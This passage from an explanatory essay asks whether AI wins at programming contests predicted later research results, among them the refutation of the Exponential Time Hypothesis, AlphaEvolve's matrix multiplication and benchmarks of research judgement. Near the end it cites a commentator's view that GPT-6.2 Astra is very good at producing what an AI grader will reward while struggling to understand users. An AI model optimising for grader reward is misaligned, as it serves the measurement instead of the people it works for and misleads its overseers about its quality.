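The algorithm would fail in a programming contest. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's own settings that even the better version does an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so the algorithm tries every choice on any input that fits into a computer. Fortnow expects that no version of it will ever beat the methods that practical 3-SAT programs already use. The algorithm also gives nothing new for other well-known hard problems,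 such as finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities. The result matters for what it rules out, and a contest judge that runs programs against a time limit could not measure that.

People contributed little to finding the algorithm, at least in Anthropic's case. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with "no human input", writing 14 million tokens. Samadi and colleagues used about 170 times as many tokens per olympiad problem in 2025, with a much weaker model, but the 14 million may cover only the run that succeeded. People did pose the question, and the paper lists 92 references to earlier work.

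People then did much of the work of understanding the results. Anthropic's researchers worked with Claude to improve the presentation, and the website that hosts the paper still labels it "Human understanding: some parts". OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* similarly calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to study them. Two of those who took on OpenAI's 3-SAT proof, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, had originally proposed the hypothesis. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof.

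Both companies also produced proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Lean checks answers as a contest's judge does, but more reliably, because a proof covers all inputs and the judge's hidden tests cover only some. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what it should. Szeider did this for OpenAI's proof and found the statement correct, though for a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. The 3-SAT problem therefore resembled a contest problem in having a fixed question and an answer that a machine could check, but it had no setter who already knew the solution.

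### Discovery by search

Other research problems resemble heuristic contests because a program can score every attempt. Google DeepMind built AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, for such problems. It works like FunSearch, the company's earlier system, but can rewrite whole programs rather than just single functions. People choose the problem and write the program that scores the results.

AlphaEvolve's best-known discovery is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (tables of numbers) using 48 multiplications, when the entries are complex numbers. The usual way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, and using his method twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. A program can apply AlphaEvolve's method repeatedly to the blocks of a larger matrix, so the number of steps for n × n matrices grows like n^(log₄ 48),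 or about n^2.79, compared with n^2.81 for Strassen's method.

Theorists already knew of methods with much lower exponents, though these are useless in practice. According to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Google DeepMind then used AI to lower the exponent to 2.37117 in August 2026, and OpenAI used AI to lower it to 2.25 in October. In November OpenAI proved 2.25 optimal for arithmetic circuits, a standard model of such calculations. Scoring candidate programs, as AlphaEvolve does, could not have proved this last result, because it covers all possible methods.

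### Did contest results predict the research results?

OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems at the ICPC World Finals thirteen months before the company refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. These two dates suggest that contest success can signal later research success, but the order of contest and research results is less clear when more dates are included.

| Date | Contests | Research |
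|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | AlphaCode 2 performs at a rating of about 1630 | FunSearch finds new record constructions in mathematics |
| May 2025 | | AlphaEvolve improves on Strassen for 4 × 4 matrices |
| September 2025 | OpenAI solves 12 of 12 ICPC problems | |
| May 2026 | | OpenAI disproves the unit-distance conjecture |
| July 2026 | OpenAI wins AtCoder's algorithm final | |
| October 2026 | | OpenAI and Anthropic refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis |

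FunSearch and AlphaEvolve made discoveries with language models that were well below the best human contestants. A model doesn't need to be a strong contestant if it can try thousands of ideas and a program can score each one. Proofs of famous conjectures came later than the first big contest wins, but the unit-distance result came two months before the AtCoder final. OpenAI's Borys Minaiev said in July that the company's models couldn't have solved most of that final's problems six months earlier. The abilities needed for the hardest contests and for open conjectures therefore seem to have emerged at about the same time.

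It is unclear whether the models that competed in contests also produced the research results. OpenAI's entry in the AtCoder final was comparable to GPT-5.6, while both companies credit the 3-SAT result to unnamed internal models, which may never have entered a contest. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses a result in quantum complexity that he partly proved in 2016, leaving a stronger version open. He recently tried GPT-5.5 on the stronger version, and it made little progress. A month later OpenAI had a proof that started from where his paper left off. His attempt was informal and may have used far less computing power than OpenAI's, but the contrast suggests that success with open problems came suddenly, between one model and the next.

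In early October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that these were less than 10% of the problems the AI had received, so it must have failed on more than 3,300. Some of those may be impossible to solve, and solving even a tenth of such a list is extraordinary. But contest scores that have already reached 100% can't predict whether a model will solve 1% or 50% of such a list.

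As with engineering scores, success in contests and in research may simply come from better general reasoning. Developers can automatically reward correct formal proofs, just as they can correct contest programs. Particle.news' *OpenAI Model Disproves Erdős's Planar Unit Distance Conjecture* describes the model behind that result as general-purpose, as were the models OpenAI used at the 2025 IOI. OpenAI also checks research ability directly, saying in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that it tests its models on open problems during development.

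If this explanation is right, a rising contest score is still a useful sign that a model reasons better, but adding more contest problems to its training wouldn't make it a better researcher. The dates above aren't enough to tell whether the explanation is right, but a company could test it by giving one of two identical models extra contest training and then trying both on the same open problems.

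Experts did not foresee the change either. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow recalls writing in 2022 that AI was a long way from even filling in the details of his proofs. He did not imagine that within five years it would find the proofs itself. He still believes that P versus NP, the biggest open question in his field, needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. The unit-distance disproof fits that view, since OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told Scientific American that the model hadn't invented anything fundamentally new.

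### Choosing the question

A model working on an open problem makes some choices of its own. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked a research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. According to Anthropic, the model tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again. It then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself and produced a new lower bound, a lesser result than the one he had asked for. The model found a question it could make progress on, but Sumner picked the area and decided that it should continue after the 650 failures.

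*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which research is worth doing. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety studies, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which the researchers strongly preferred one proposal. They estimate that another researcher would agree with 77% of these preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%.

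With 92 pairs, chance moves a score by about five percentage points either way, so 60% is only slightly better than guessing but far below 77%. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had earned full marks on 18 olympiad problems. The test is too small to show that models had become worse at judging proposals, but it gave no sign of improvement.

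The labels, though, record what researchers prefer, not which studies would have succeeded. Experts themselves would disagree with almost a quarter of the labels. Before May 2026, mathematicians might well have given a low score to a proposal to disprove the unit-distance conjecture, and they would have been wrong. A model with better judgement than the experts would lose points where it disagreed with them.

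*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests models' research proposals without asking for opinions. It gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions well but fell far short on concrete approaches. This test has a similar weakness, since it would count a brilliant idea as a miss if no human group pursued it in 2026.

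Models do much better once someone has set the question. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code, so programming skill played no part. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computing power for experiments as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

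*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a similar result for AI agents that tried to reduce faults such as deception in smaller models. Public benchmarks measured each fault. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

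Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, measured models against the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than his but mostly failed to pick better questions. Their questions were not necessarily bad, since he is a very high standard, but the result suggests that the models are further ahead in answering research questions than in finding them.

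### Is the gap growing?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Verifiable tasks, such as writing contest programs and formal proofs, have answers that can be checked reliably.

This gap is to be expected, because nobody can mark a choice of research question within seconds, the way a judge can mark a program during training. Training on marked tasks may also do some harm. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will reward. This is one commentator's impression, but it fits the model's poor results on TASTE and on Epoch AI's work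 tasks.

The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker than the evidence that it exists. On verifiable tasks, AI went from olympiad problems to famous conjectures in about a year. On other tasks, hardly any tests have tracked models for long, and the apparent rate of progress can depend on the measure. In TasteVal, the best models' efficiency compared with experts has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration.

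"Open-ended" also covers very different kinds of tasks. Designing an experiment is open-ended, and models now do it better than experts when the goal is a measurable score. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) divides tasks by whether they have a number that anyone can check. AI could take over the tasks that do, leaving people to decide which numbers are worth improving. Contests don't test that decision, because the problem setter has already made it.
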